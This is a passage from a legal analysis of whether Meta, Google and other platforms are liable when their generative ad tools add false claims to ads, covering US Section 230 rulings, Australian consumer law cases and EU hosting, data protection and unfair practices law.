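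In Suddeth, the plaintiffs were financial professionals whose identities scammers had used. John Suddeth, an adviser in Florida, said that ads with his name, photograph and invented quotations promoted shares in Pheton Holdings, which lost about 90% of their value within minutes on 29 July 2025. According to the district court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), his lawyers wrote that the scammers had "uploaded creative assets" and that Meta had reviewed, delivered and optimised the ads. They did not allege that Meta had helped make the ads.

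### The three tools and the test for material contribution

Section 230 is a defence, so Meta had to show that it applied. The plaintiffs only had to allege facts that, if true, would leave its application open to dispute. Both sides agreed that Meta provides an interactive computer service, but they disagreed about whether the ads came entirely from others.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, answers that question with the material contribution test. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, it held that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". A platform that only corrects the spelling in a fraudulent ad does not meet this test, because the correction does not contribute to the fraud.

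The Bouck plaintiffs based their argument on three tools, which Seeborg described in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*. Flexible Format chooses which of an advertiser's pictures and other materials to show, in what layout and on which Meta service, based on what Meta predicts will perform best. Dynamic Creative combines a set of images, videos, texts and buttons into different versions for different viewers. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new variations of the text, alter pictures and add features such as a button for joining a WhatsApp group. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 variations of ads featuring Subramanian.

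Seeborg relied mainly on Advantage+ Creative. He reasoned that the ads were unlawful because of the false statements that persuaded people to click, so if Meta's model had generated some of those statements, Meta had contributed to what made the ads unlawful. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything objectionable. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the words without "inspiration from the scammers", but held that the words were "still the creation of Meta".

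In Suddeth, Seeborg found that only the scammers had chosen to use the advisers' likenesses and invent their endorsements. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had developed the ads by amplifying them, which he called "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He followed two Ninth Circuit decisions, one about drug sales and the other about the dating app Grindr, that protected services whose features had connected users who went on to cause harm. The Ninth Circuit had also ruled in Calise v. Meta that helping advertisers does not by itself remove the protection (Stieber, 2024). In June 2026 a federal judge in Maryland also ruled for Meta over scam property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*.

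The two March rulings therefore treat writing an ad differently from delivering it. If a customer sued over the joint capsules, the platform could lose its protection for the words "clinically proven", but probably not for its decision to show the ad mostly to older women. The customer would have a better argument about the writing than the Bouck plaintiffs had, because the capsule seller supplied a true statement that the model made false, whereas the scammers in Bouck wanted a fraudulent ad and allegedly got a more persuasive one.

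The distinction is less clear in the actual scams. In Suddeth, Seeborg treated the false endorsement as the core of the illegality and attributed it to the scammers. In the June order in Bouck, he also identified the endorsement as the false statement that mattered to the investors. The scammers presumably chose Subramanian. If they also supplied her picture, and Meta's model added only a promise of high returns, a jury would have had to decide whether that promise contributed materially to a deception that depended on her name. The scammers in Suddeth may also have used Advantage+ Creative. Much of the difference between the outcomes comes from what the lawyers alleged.

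### The promises Meta's tool added for a Reuters reporter

Seeborg supported his reasoning with an experiment by the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz, whose article about it Nation.Africa republished as *How Meta's 'Trusted Experts' helped me run scam ads on Facebook*. Horwitz set up a flimsy website for an invented crypto business. In November 2025, he placed ads in which he asked people whether they wanted to make 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He limited the text to that question on lawyers' advice, to avoid committing a crime.

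Advantage+ then offered Horwitz ten alternatives with new pictures and text. One read "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and invited people to start earning "a steady weekly income with our proven system". The tool had turned his question into a promise, though he had no such system. Meta suggested that he authorise all ten versions and let the platform direct his money to whichever performed best. He declined, partly because some of the claims broke Reuters' rule against false statements, so the generated versions never ran. His original ads reached more than 20,000 people.

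Seeborg wrote that Horwitz had told the tool what kind of ad he wanted. By Horwitz's account, he had already written the ad, and the tool generated alternatives he hadn't asked for. That version makes Meta's contribution look larger than it does in the ruling. Horwitz's single test is good evidence that the tool could add fraudulent promises to an ad in late 2025, but it can't show that the tool did so for the CLEU scammers, whose ads had run many months earlier.

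Horwitz could also refuse the alternatives, which gives Meta an argument. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, point out that courts have treated a tool as neutral when it suggests wording and leaves the choice to the user. They think the same logic should protect generative tools, because a model works the same way whether the advertiser is honest or not. (Their note places Bouck in the Central District of California, but Seeborg sits in the Northern District.)

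That shows the model does not favour fraud, but somebody still has to be responsible for the words it adds. Section 230 allows the same content to have two providers, so a scammer who approves a sentence isn't necessarily its only provider. Meta also couldn't rely on the advertiser's choice if it had changed an ad without the advertiser's approval, as REI said happened with its bicycle.

### Does Meta know what its software has seen?

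Losing Section 230 protection does not make a platform liable. The plaintiffs still had to state a valid claim, and one of theirs was that Meta had aided and abetted fraud. In California, aiding and abetting requires substantial assistance and actual knowledge of the particular wrong. Meta argued that it knew, at most, that fraud was common on its platforms.

Seeborg agreed that general knowledge would not normally be enough, and that approving a fraudulent ad in routine review does not usually prove that the reviewer recognised the fraud. But he thought these ads were "facially ridiculous". In them, a prominent Bank of America strategist appeared to offer free stock tips on WhatsApp for "AI Investment" and promise daily returns higher than the stock market's average annual return. Seeborg held that if a jury found that such ads had passed Meta's review, it could infer that Meta had known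 they were fraudulent.

Meta responded that its review relies heavily on automated systems, which Seeborg called "confounding". He wrote that Meta chose to give the first check to software, so it could not use that choice to claim it "had no idea what was going on". He added that Meta might have acquired knowledge even earlier, when a scammer asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

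Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* objects that Judge Seeborg dealt superficially with the question of when a machine "knows" something. If Seeborg meant that Meta had been wilfully blind, Goldman argues, the judge should have examined whether leaving review to software counts as wilful blindness, since machines now screen a great deal of material without human involvement.

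The law professor Rebecca Tushnet is more concerned about the consequences. In *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, she writes that Meta did lack specific knowledge, and that the decision in effect allows general knowledge to count. She adds that it penalises Meta for having automated review, when a platform with no review would have escaped this argument. She also asks how the plaintiffs could have reasonably relied on the ads, as an ordinary fraud claim requires, if the ads were as ridiculous as Seeborg thought.

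Goldman is right that the reasoning has a gap. The review software presumably classed the ads as acceptable, so attributing its result to Meta would mean that Meta mistakenly believed the ads were fine. Seeborg instead treated Meta as knowing what a person would have noticed at a glance. That is close to holding that Meta should have known, which can establish negligence but not aiding and abetting.

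Seeborg's alternative theory partly answers Tushnet's point about incentives, because a platform that stopped reviewing ads would still have a generator that had processed the scammer's request. But that theory has the same gap, because processing a request doesn't mean recognising it as fraudulent. On reliance, the plaintiffs could reply that they were persuaded largely by what the false advisers told them later.

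Plaintiffs would do better to show that the software had flagged the danger. Santa Clara County, for example, alleges in its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) that since 2024 Meta has charged higher prices to advertisers it identifies as likely fraudsters and has continued to run their ads. If that is true, people at Meta decided in advance how to treat suspicious advertisers, and the system applied their decision to particular ones. A court could hold Meta responsible for that without a theory of machine knowledge, although a warning that fraud is likely is still less than certainty.

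None of this would help much against Meta in the capsule case, because the ad doesn't look false and the seller is honest, so there is no fraud for Meta to aid.

A capsule customer would therefore need a different claim. Seeborg allowed the negligence claim to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had done more than fail to stop other people's fraud. He held that the rule against recovering purely financial losses did not apply, since Meta's contract with its users did not cover this conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts that reasoning, because California's highest court indicated in 2019 that the rule applies even between parties with no contract. If it is right, a customer who had only lost money still couldn't recover for negligence.

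Baran and colleagues at Katten argue that if Meta counts as the ad's creator, it could be directly liable under the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, without proof of knowledge or intent. They go too far in suggesting that a plaintiff would only need to show that Meta had provided the tool, because the plaintiff would also have to prove that the ad was false and caused harm. The Act protects commercial interests, so a rival supplement maker might be able to use it but a disappointed customer could not. Seeborg was deciding whether Section 230 applied and did not rule on any such claim.

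### Forrest and the missing records

Almost two years before Bouck, another judge of the same court had gone further. In *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over ads that falsely showed him endorsing cryptocurrency and other investments. He alleged that Meta's software determined how the finished ads looked, mixed and matched their components, and used generative AI to favour versions that people would respond to.

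Judge Casey Pitts acknowledged that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked or what they had added. He ruled that it was enough for the moment that they affected the ads in a way that could "at least potentially contribute to their illegality". Seeborg later read this as accepting that optimising an ad's appearance for engagement was sufficient at the pleading stage, and considered the allegations in Bouck stronger because they included generated text and images.

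Goldman argues in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* that Pitts should have required Forrest to specify what Meta had added. He compares the case to Goddard v. Google, decided about 15 years earlier, in which Section 230 protected Google even though the plaintiff said Google's suggestions had contributed to scam ads. He also complains that courts have never defined a "neutral tool", although they have used the phrase since Roommates.com.

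He has a good point about specifics. Brightening a photograph of Forrest may attract more victims, but it doesn't make the endorsement any more false. But a tool like Dynamic Creative can create a false claim by combining accurate pieces. A plaintiff should be able to rely on that kind of change, but should have to identify it.

Identifying it requires records that only the platform has, and in Forrest's case Meta had not kept them. On 10 August 2026 the court sanctioned Meta for losing data about how it had optimised the scam ads, according to an update to Goldman's article. The court found that Meta's conduct showed "gross negligence". It held that any reasonable social media company would have known that such data was central to Section 230, and that Meta had a duty to preserve the data from 2019, or from whenever it became available.

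If an ad's delivery records are incomplete, the court will now assume that every optimisation Meta's system created for that ad appeared in a version people saw. Meta may not criticise Forrest for failing to prove something the lost data could have shown, and it must pay his legal fees for the dispute. If the jury finds that Meta meant to deprive him of the data, it may also infer that the data was unfavourable to Meta.

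These sanctions settle which optimisations ran. Forrest must still show that they contributed to what made the ads unlawful, since some may have only cropped a picture. But the ruling gives platforms a strong reason to keep a record of every version they generate. Without that record, a customer who saw one of 40 versions might never be able to prove who wrote it.

### How securities law ended Bouck

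Meta's second attempt to get Bouck dismissed relied on the theory that had defeated its first. In 1995 Congress made securities fraud class actions harder to bring by requiring more detailed complaints. Plaintiffs' lawyers began to use state law instead, and in 1998 Congress passed the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act (SLUSA) to stop them. The Act bars certain state-law class actions that allege deception "in connection with the purchase or sale" of a covered security, which generally means one listed on a national exchange.

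The parties disputed only whether the misrepresentation was connected to the purchase or sale of the shares. Under a 2014 Supreme Court decision, it must make a significant difference to somebody's decision to buy or sell. The plaintiffs argued that the ads had never mentioned CLEU and had only brought them into contact with the scammers. Seeborg replied that, by their own account, they would not have joined the groups or bought the shares without the false endorsements. He wrote that the plaintiffs were "trying to have it both ways", because if the misrepresentations mattered, SLUSA barred the suit, and if they did not, Meta had not caused the losses.

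He dismissed the case without prejudice on 11 June 2026, so the plaintiffs can sue again under federal securities law or in another form that SLUSA permits. Goldman suspects they won't, because such claims are hard to plead and it may be impossible to hold Meta liable under them. The Supreme Court does not let private plaintiffs sue for aiding and abetting securities fraud, so the investors would have to show that Meta itself committed the fraud, intentionally or at least recklessly.

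Judge William Orrick dismissed two related suits on 17 July, following Seeborg's reasoning. The plaintiffs in Daigneau and Irving had bought shares in two other companies and also blamed Meta's tools for creating and targeting the ads. Shopifreaks' *Meta beats two class actions blaming its scam ads* (2026) put their claimed losses at roughly $30 million and reported that these dismissals were also without prejudice. The investors in both cases have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026). There appears to be no appeal in Bouck.

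SLUSA would not bar a suit over an ad for an ordinary product, such as capsules, because the product is not a security. A customer misled by the words "clinically proven" could join a class action under state law and cite Seeborg's March reasoning on Section 230.

The customer could not expect other judges to follow the ruling, though, because a district court's decision does not bind other courts, or even other judges of the same court. Seeborg also based this ruling on assumed facts, in a case he later decided he had no jurisdiction to hear.

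A binding decision may take years. In a separate case about the design of social media, the Ninth Circuit ruled on 10 August 2026 that companies must wait until the end of a case to appeal the loss of Section 230 protection, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains. If another judge followed Bouck, Meta would have to exchange evidence and perhaps go to trial before it could appeal. The pending appeals in Daigneau and Irving challenge rulings about securities law.

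### Newer suits and other ways to sue

Suddeth is unlikely to settle the question. Seeborg gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint, and they could have tried to add allegations about Meta's generative tools. According to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026), they instead dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp groups. Meta called the concession "fatal". Seeborg heard arguments in early August 2026 and does not appear to have ruled since.

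Santa Clara County's suit is a more promising test. The county filed it on 11 May 2026 on behalf of the people of California, and seeks an injunction, restitution and civil penalties under the state's false advertising and unfair competition laws. SLUSA should not bar the suit, because it is a public enforcement action about many kinds of scams, including those involving health products and goods that never arrive.

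The county alleges that Meta's tools create and improve scam ads. It cites the warning in Meta's terms that the output may be misleading to show that Meta is aware of the risk. Its evidence on the tools comes mainly from Meta's descriptions of them and from the Reuters test, so it will probably need Meta's records to prove that the tools wrote particular scam ads. Other parts of the complaint concern Meta's failure to remove scams, which is closer to what Section 230 has traditionally protected. Goldman told American Banker, in *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*, that Section 230 could still shield Meta from the county's claims.

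Plaintiffs can avoid the question of authorship by suing over Meta's own promises. After the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in Calise, the plaintiffs could no longer sue Meta as the publisher of scam ads, but they could claim that it had broken its contract with users. Judge Jeffrey White then allowed contract claims to proceed. He called the terms at issue "unambiguous and well-defined promises from Meta to users", according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*. Seeborg, however, had dismissed the contract claims in both Bouck and Suddeth because he found that Meta's terms contained only duties for users and advertisers and statements of Meta's aims.

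Calise was before the Ninth Circuit again in August 2026, when consumer advocates filed the National Consumer Law Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026). If White's reading prevails, a Facebook user who bought the capsules might be able to sue Meta for failing to act against the ad, without proving that Meta's model wrote "clinically proven". The user would still have to find a promise by Meta that covered misleading ads from honest sellers as well as scams.

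## Google in Australia and eBay in Europe: when a platform is liable for ads it displays

Australia has no law as broad as Section 230, but its High Court has cleared Google over misleading ads on its results pages. In *Google Inc. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013), all five judges ruled for Google, most of them because the advertisers had determined what the ads said. Under European law, a platform's liability also depends partly on how involved it was in the ad. A platform will find it harder to rely on either approach when its own model writes the words.

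### Four ads under other companies' names

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Google in July 2007 over "sponsored links", the text ads above and beside its search results. Someone who searched for Harvey World Travel could see an ad with that name as its headline, but it linked to a competitor, STA Travel. Other ads used "Honda .com.au" to bring people to the classified ads site Carsales, and the names of a dog trainer and a car magazine to bring people to their competitors.

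By the time the case reached the High Court, nobody disputed that the ads were misleading. The dispute was over whether Google had misled people or only the advertisers had. Section 52 of the Trade Practices Act 1974 prohibited misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, and liability was strict. (The same rule is now section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law.)

With Google's keyword insertion feature, an advertiser supplies a list of keywords, and when a search matches one of them, Google's software puts that keyword in the ad's headline. An agency working for the classified ads business Trading Post uploaded a batch of 246 keywords that included "just 4x4s magazine", the name of a competitor's magazine. The software then produced an ad with that name above Trading Post's web address, although nobody had typed out the finished ad.

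### Why the Federal Court held Google responsible

The trial judge decided that Google had only passed on the advertisers' claims. Three appeal judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google Inc* (2012). They reasoned that a user asks Google a question and receives Google's answer. In their view, Google falsely told users where to find information about Harvey World Travel when it showed STA Travel's address under that name.

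Google compared itself to a billboard owner. The appeal judges replied that a billboard owner is not concerned with the content of the message, whereas "Google created the message which it presents". They considered it irrelevant that users could see the links were ads, because they were judging Google's conduct, not who had paid for the ads.

The judges also refused Google the publisher's defence, which protects a business that receives an ad for publication in the ordinary course of business and neither knows nor has reason to suspect that publishing it would break the law. Harvey World Travel was a client of Google, so the judges thought any reasonable person in Google's position would have suspected that a competitor's use of that name was misleading. The trial judge had already rejected the defence for the dog-training ad, because the ad was still running two weeks after the trainer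 complained to Google. A Google employee had advised the trainer to contact his competitor.

This reasoning went too far. If answering a search were enough to make Google responsible, Google would be making every claim in every search ad, which Justice Heydon of the High Court called "a very extreme conclusion". The appeal judges also gave weight to "broad match", a setting under which Google's algorithms decide which searches are close enough to a keyword to trigger the ad. But all four advertisers had chosen "exact match", which shows the ad only when the search is identical to the keyword.

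### Which facts about authorship mattered

Three of the five High Court judges, in a joint judgment, called it "critical" that the advertiser was the author of the ad even when it used keyword insertion. The advertiser specified the headline, the web address, the text and the keywords, and decided whether to use keyword insertion. Google's technology "merely assembles information provided by others", so Google did not create the ads "in any authorial sense".

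Justice Heydon, writing separately, explained that the tool inserts the advertiser's keyword, not the user's search. An advertiser could have produced the same ads without the tool by typing a separate headline for each keyword.

The judges also reasoned that ordinary users would have taken the claims to be the advertiser's, because each ad appeared under the heading "Sponsored Links" and displayed the advertiser's address. Under Australian law, an intermediary that passes on someone else's false statement is liable for it only if reasonable people would think the intermediary had adopted or endorsed it. An estate agent won on this basis in 2004 after putting a seller's inaccurate survey diagram in a brochure.

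The Honda ad was the hardest for Google to explain. In March 2006 a Google employee recommended that Carsales use keyword insertion in all its ads, sent it a list of keywords that included "Honda .com.au", and two days later added that keyword to the Carsales account. The joint judgment accepted that such help could be relevant but held that the evidence did not prove that Google's staff, rather than the advertiser, had chosen the keywords. That holding seems generous to Google, because it suggests that a platform can propose the misleading words, and even enter them, without becoming their author, as long as the advertiser has the final decision. On that view, an advertiser who selects one of AdLlama's suggestions would probably be the author of that text too.

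Justice Hayne agreed that Google should win, but only because of how the ACCC had argued its case. The ACCC alleged that Google had made the false claims, but users didn't think it had. In his view, showing people a misleading ad is itself conduct that can mislead them, whether or not the publisher endorses the ad. He pointed out that the publisher's defence would have little purpose if publishers were liable only for ads they had endorsed. No other judge adopted this view, but the ACCC has since used it against Meta.

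### If Google's model had written the headline

Suppose the seller of joint capsules advertises on Google in Australia, and Google's model writes the headline "Clinically proven joint relief", although the seller's page mentions only trials of one ingredient. Users would still assume the seller wrote the headline, since they would see a label and the seller's address. But the joint judgment's main reason for clearing Google would no longer apply, because Google's software added the word "proven" rather than only assembling what the seller had provided.

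The 2013 ruling probably would not protect Google here, although no Australian court appears to have decided such a case. Google could argue that only appearances matter, because the test is whether users would think it had adopted the claim. But courts developed that test for businesses that pass on information from somebody else, and nobody gave Google this claim to pass on. An earlier decision quoted in the joint judgment protects a carrier that "is and is seen to be a mere conduit", and Google would only be seen as one.

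The answer would differ for tools that do less. A headline copied from the advertiser's website resembles keyword insertion and the estate agent's brochure, which the agent prepared from information the seller gave him. The Phlo ad is harder because Google and Phlo disagree about where the phrase "Weight loss Injections" came from. If it came from Phlo's website, as Google said, Google would have a good defence in Australia. If the tool took it from a user's search, as Phlo said, Justice Heydon's explanation would not help Google, because he relied on the fact that keyword insertion did not take words from users' searches.

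The publisher's defence, now section 251 of the Australian Consumer Law, would help Google little with generated text. It covers ads that a publisher has "received", and Google doesn't receive text that its own model generates. Google's contract with the seller would not settle whether Google is liable either. The Federal Court held that a term making customers solely responsible for their ads does not determine whether Google has misled the user. The High Court reversed that court's decision, but its reasons did not depend on the contract. The seller would be liable for the headline whether or not Google is.

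### The ACCC's case against Meta

In its case against Meta, which it began in 2022, the ACCC argues that the platform helped advertisers to break the law, an argument it had not made against Google in 2013. It alleges that Meta published scam ads in which well-known Australians appeared to endorse cryptocurrency or other money-making schemes, and that Meta aided and abetted the advertisers or was knowingly concerned in what they did. The case covers 245 ads. According to Country News' *No end in sight for celeb bait Facebook ad battle*, the people shown in them include Andrew Forrest, who is also suing Meta in California, and the television presenter David Koch.

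One part of the case follows Justice Hayne's reasoning. The ACCC says Meta targeted users with these ads, knew it had a problem with such scams, and did not adopt reasonable safeguards or put warnings on the ads. It argues that, taken together, this was misleading conduct by Meta, regardless of who made the claims in the ads.

The claim that Meta was an accessory depends on what Meta knew. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms, Inc. (formerly Facebook, Inc.)* (2025), the ACCC does not allege that any employee knew the precise content of the 245 ads. It argues that the court should attribute this knowledge to Meta because Meta's review system processed each ad before it appeared. The ACCC cites a High Court judge's suggestion that a company's systems can show what the company did or intended, without proof about any particular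 employee.

Judge Seeborg reached a similar result in Bouck, but the ACCC's argument is more careful because it separates two kinds of knowledge. The ACCC says that Meta knew through its systems what each ad contained, and knew from years of complaints that such ads were usually false. Meta replies that an accessory must know that the particular ad is misleading when it appears. The ACCC accepts that its argument is somewhat novel. The argument is strongest for ads that follow a recognisable pattern, such as a celebrity recommending a crypto scheme. It would be weaker for ads that use the phrase "clinically proven", which is true in some ads and false in others.

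No court has decided whether Meta is liable. In August 2024 a judge struck out the ACCC's statement of claim, and the ACCC rewrote it to cover only the ads it had identified. On 5 September 2025 Justice Abraham refused Meta's request to strike out the new version. She held that what a platform must know to be an accessory was a question of public interest, which the court could properly decide only at the full hearing. *Misleading or deceptive advertising*, a February 2026 review by the law firm Maddocks, reported that the court had scheduled another case management hearing for March but had not set a date for the final hearing. Country News describes a dispute over which evidence Meta must produce.

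The ACCC says that Meta supplies the tools advertisers use to build and target ads, but its case does not depend on Meta's software having written any of the 245 ads. Even if the ACCC wins, the case will not settle whether a platform is liable when its model adds a false claim to an honest seller's ad.

### When a European host loses its protection

Since the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, European Union law has protected a "host", a service that stores information for its users, from liability for that information. The protection applies only if the host does not know that the information is illegal, and removes it promptly once it does. This protection is narrower than Section 230's because a platform loses it by ignoring a clear complaint, and a court can still order a protected platform to stop an infringement.

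In Google France (2010), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered whether the rule covers search ads. Louis Vuitton had found that searches for its trademarks brought up ads for sites selling imitations, and that Google let advertisers combine those trademarks with keywords such as "imitation" and "copy". The Court held that the advertisers, not Google, were using the trademarks. It also ruled that Google was protected as a host only if its role was neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive, with no knowledge of or control over the ads' content.

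Google did not lose its protection merely because it charged for ads, set the payment terms or matched keywords to searches. But the Court said that any part Google played in drafting the commercial message or selecting keywords was relevant, and left French courts to decide what Google had done. The remark about drafting had limited importance in 2010, when advertisers generally wrote their own search ads, but it may now be the most important sentence in the ruling because Google's models write headlines.

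The Court went further in L'Oréal v eBay (2011). L'Oréal had sued over counterfeit cosmetics, testers not intended for sale and other goods sold on eBay. Besides storing listings, eBay helped some sellers improve and promote their offers, and bought Google ads that led to them. The Court held that a marketplace plays an active role if it optimises the presentation of particular offers or promotes them, and so cannot claim protection for the data in those offers. Even a neutral marketplace loses protection if it knows of facts that would have led a careful business to recognise the illegality. The companies settled in 2014, so the English courts never applied these tests to eBay's conduct in a final judgment.

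A literal reading of the eBay ruling would deny protection to almost every modern ad platform, because these platforms sell optimisation and promotion. The Court was more cautious in a 2021 case about YouTube. It held that automatically indexing videos and recommending them based on users' preferences did not prove that YouTube had specific knowledge of illegal uploads. A court could treat ad delivery the same way, since an auction can choose who sees an ad without changing the ad's claims.

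Platforms are less likely to keep their protection when they write ads. The 2010 test requires the platform to be passive, and a model that adds "proven" to a seller's description is not passive. Meta could still argue that its model works automatically, which the test treats as a sign of neutrality. The Court also referred to knowledge or control, and a platform that can decide what its model may write has a good deal of control over the ad, even if nobody there has read it. This makes the European test easier to apply to software than the American rules on aiding and abetting, although the Court has not yet ruled on generated ads.

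### What the Digital Services Act kept

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, moved the hosting rule into Article 6 and kept its substance. The protection covers information provided by "a recipient of the service", which for an ad means the advertiser. The Act's introductory text adds that a platform has no protection for information it provides itself. This challenges Meta's or Google's protection more directly than the active role argument does, because they would have to explain how words their own model wrote came from the advertiser. Their best answer would be that the advertiser approved the words, but they couldn't say that if the advertiser never saw them.

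The platform could still keep its protection for the rest of the ad. If the capsule seller's own description is false and the model adds a different false claim, a court could protect the platform from liability for the seller's claim but not for the model's.

The Act does not require platforms to monitor everything they store, and a platform that voluntarily searches for illegal content does not lose its protection for doing so. This reduces the disincentive to review ads that Tushnet identified in Bouck, where reviewing ads helped to prove Meta's knowledge. A complaint can give a platform knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A bare complaint that the capsule ad is untrue might not be enough. A complaint would be more likely to meet the test if it attached the seller's page, which refers to trials of a single ingredient.

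Under consumer law, a site where consumers can buy from traders also loses protection if it presents an offer in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the site itself, or someone under its control, is providing the product or the information. The Court of Justice applied a similar idea to Amazon in a 2022 trademark case brought by the shoe designer Christian Louboutin. Amazon displays its own offers and other sellers' in a uniform style under its logo, and the court held that it could be using a trademark in another seller's ad if users would connect the ad with Amazon. A labelled search ad that shows the seller's address gives a much weaker impression that the offer comes from the platform.

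As with Section 230, a customer or regulator who defeats the protection still has to show that the platform broke some other law.

### Russmedia and personal data in ads

In Russmedia, decided on 2 December 2025, that other law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2018 an unknown person placed an ad on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace. The ad falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. A second court overturned the award because it considered Russmedia a protected host, and a third referred the case to the Court of Justice.

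Under the GDPR, the "controller" of personal data is whoever decides why and how to process it, alone or with others. The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the ad, together with the person who had placed it. Russmedia's terms allowed it to copy, change and pass on users' ads for its own commercial purposes. It also decided how the site presented the ads and let people advertise anonymously. The Court's adviser had recommended treating the marketplace as a processor of the data, acting for the advertiser.

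The Court then held that, before publication, the marketplace must identify ads that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describes. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the ad unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. It must also take measures against the copying of such ads. The marketplace cannot use hosting protection as a defence if it breaches these duties, and the Court did not regard them as a general duty to monitor content, which EU law forbids.

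This is much stricter than the eBay case, where the marketplace could usually wait for a complaint. But the ruling concerns personal data, not misleading claims in general. The words "clinically proven" contain no personal data, so Russmedia would not require a platform to check them. If the capsule ad included a photograph of a real customer and said she had arthritis, the platform might have to confirm her consent before publishing the ad. If the model had invented the woman, the GDPR would probably not apply, even though the ad could be just as misleading.

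Fake celebrity endorsements fall between these examples. A photograph of Andrew Forrest is personal data, and a platform that counts as a controller needs a lawful basis for using it. But a false investment tip normally reveals nothing about his health or another sensitive subject, so the specific duty to check ads before publication would not apply. It is also unclear how far the ruling extends beyond marketplaces, though it could reach other platforms, because many have terms that give them similar rights over users' content. The case arose under the old Directive, but the Digital Services Act is unlikely to change the result because it also leaves the GDPR unaffected.

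### Who counts as a trader

The main EU law on misleading ads is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It applies to a "trader", meaning anyone acting for purposes relating to their business, or acting in a trader's name or on a trader's behalf. The capsule seller is clearly a trader, but someone who sells a few used things online may not be. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that a woman with eight listings on a Bulgarian site was not automatically a trader.

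A trader can break the Directive without being careless. In CHS Tour Services (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised certain hotels as exclusive to it. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but broke the promise without the agency's knowledge. The Court held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the trader has taken proper professional care. An advertiser whose tool adds a false claim is unlikely to be treated better than an agency whose suppliers deceived it. National courts and authorities can also require traders to prove factual claims, and treat a claim as false if the proof is missing or inadequate.

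A platform is a business, but the Directive covers only practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. In a second case from 2013, the Court held that a German newspaper publisher was not subject to the Directive for failing to label sponsored articles, because the articles promoted other companies' products and not the newspaper. It also noted that the Directive can apply to both businesses when one carries out commercial practices on the other's behalf. A platform that writes "clinically proven" for a seller fits that description better than a newspaper that prints finished copy. If a court accepted this, the platform could be liable without knowing about the claim, provided it had also lost its protection as a host.

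Since May 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the end of the contract. A customer who spent $30 on the capsules might therefore have an easier claim in Europe, at least against the seller, than in an American negligence suit.

### The Amazon seller and the wrong price

On 3 March 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with an advertiser's lack of control over part of its offer on Amazon. The offer compared the seller's price with the manufacturer's recommended price, which was wrong, so the discount was misleading. Amazon had reserved the right to enter and change the recommended price, and the seller had no control over it.

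The court held the seller liable for the misleading offer as a perpetrator, not as someone who had assisted Amazon. The offer appeared in the seller's name, and the seller had chosen to let Amazon publish it without keeping full control of its content. The court reasoned that a business taking advantage of a large platform's reach must also accept the risk that the platform will make mistakes.

A seller can therefore be liable for what a platform adds to its offer, and an ad tool adding a claim is a very similar case. The seller had a better excuse than most users of such tools, because it couldn't have corrected the recommended price even if it had noticed the mistake. But it had agreed to sell on Amazon under its own name, whereas Golden Vape had no part in the Google ad that Shoparade made from its listing.

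The ruling is less severe than it may appear because it concerned an order to stop, which German unfair competition law allows without proof of fault. Damages require intent or negligence. The seller of the capsules might therefore have to withdraw "clinically proven" but owe no damages under that law if it could not have prevented the phrase. If it could have read the ad but didn't, a court might well find it negligent. In another Amazon case decided the same day, the Federal Court held that sellers must check their listings for changes when the platform lets other people alter them.

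In 2020, however, the court held that a seller of adhesive tape was not responsible for Amazon reviews saying the tape relieved pain, a claim the seller was not allowed to make. The seller had not adopted the reviews, and readers could see that they came from customers. Readers can't see that a generated headline in the capsule seller's own ad came from anyone but the seller. The headline is much more like the recommended price than a review, so a German court would probably attribute it to the seller.

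## Rytr: can the model or its maker be liable?

Every business that a court or regulator has held responsible so far, from Golden Vape to LeadClick, was a company that someone could name and pursue. The model that wrote "clinically proven" is not a company or a person and cannot be liable under present law, although the company that made it can be. The FTC acted against the maker of a writing tool called Rytr over what customers might do with its output, but later set aside its own order.

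### Why a model cannot be sued

Only a legal person can be liable, meaning a human or a company that can hold rights and owe duties. Companies qualify because the law lets them own property, appear in court and pay what a judge orders. An ad model has nothing to pay with, so it could not refund a customer $30 if a judge ordered it to.

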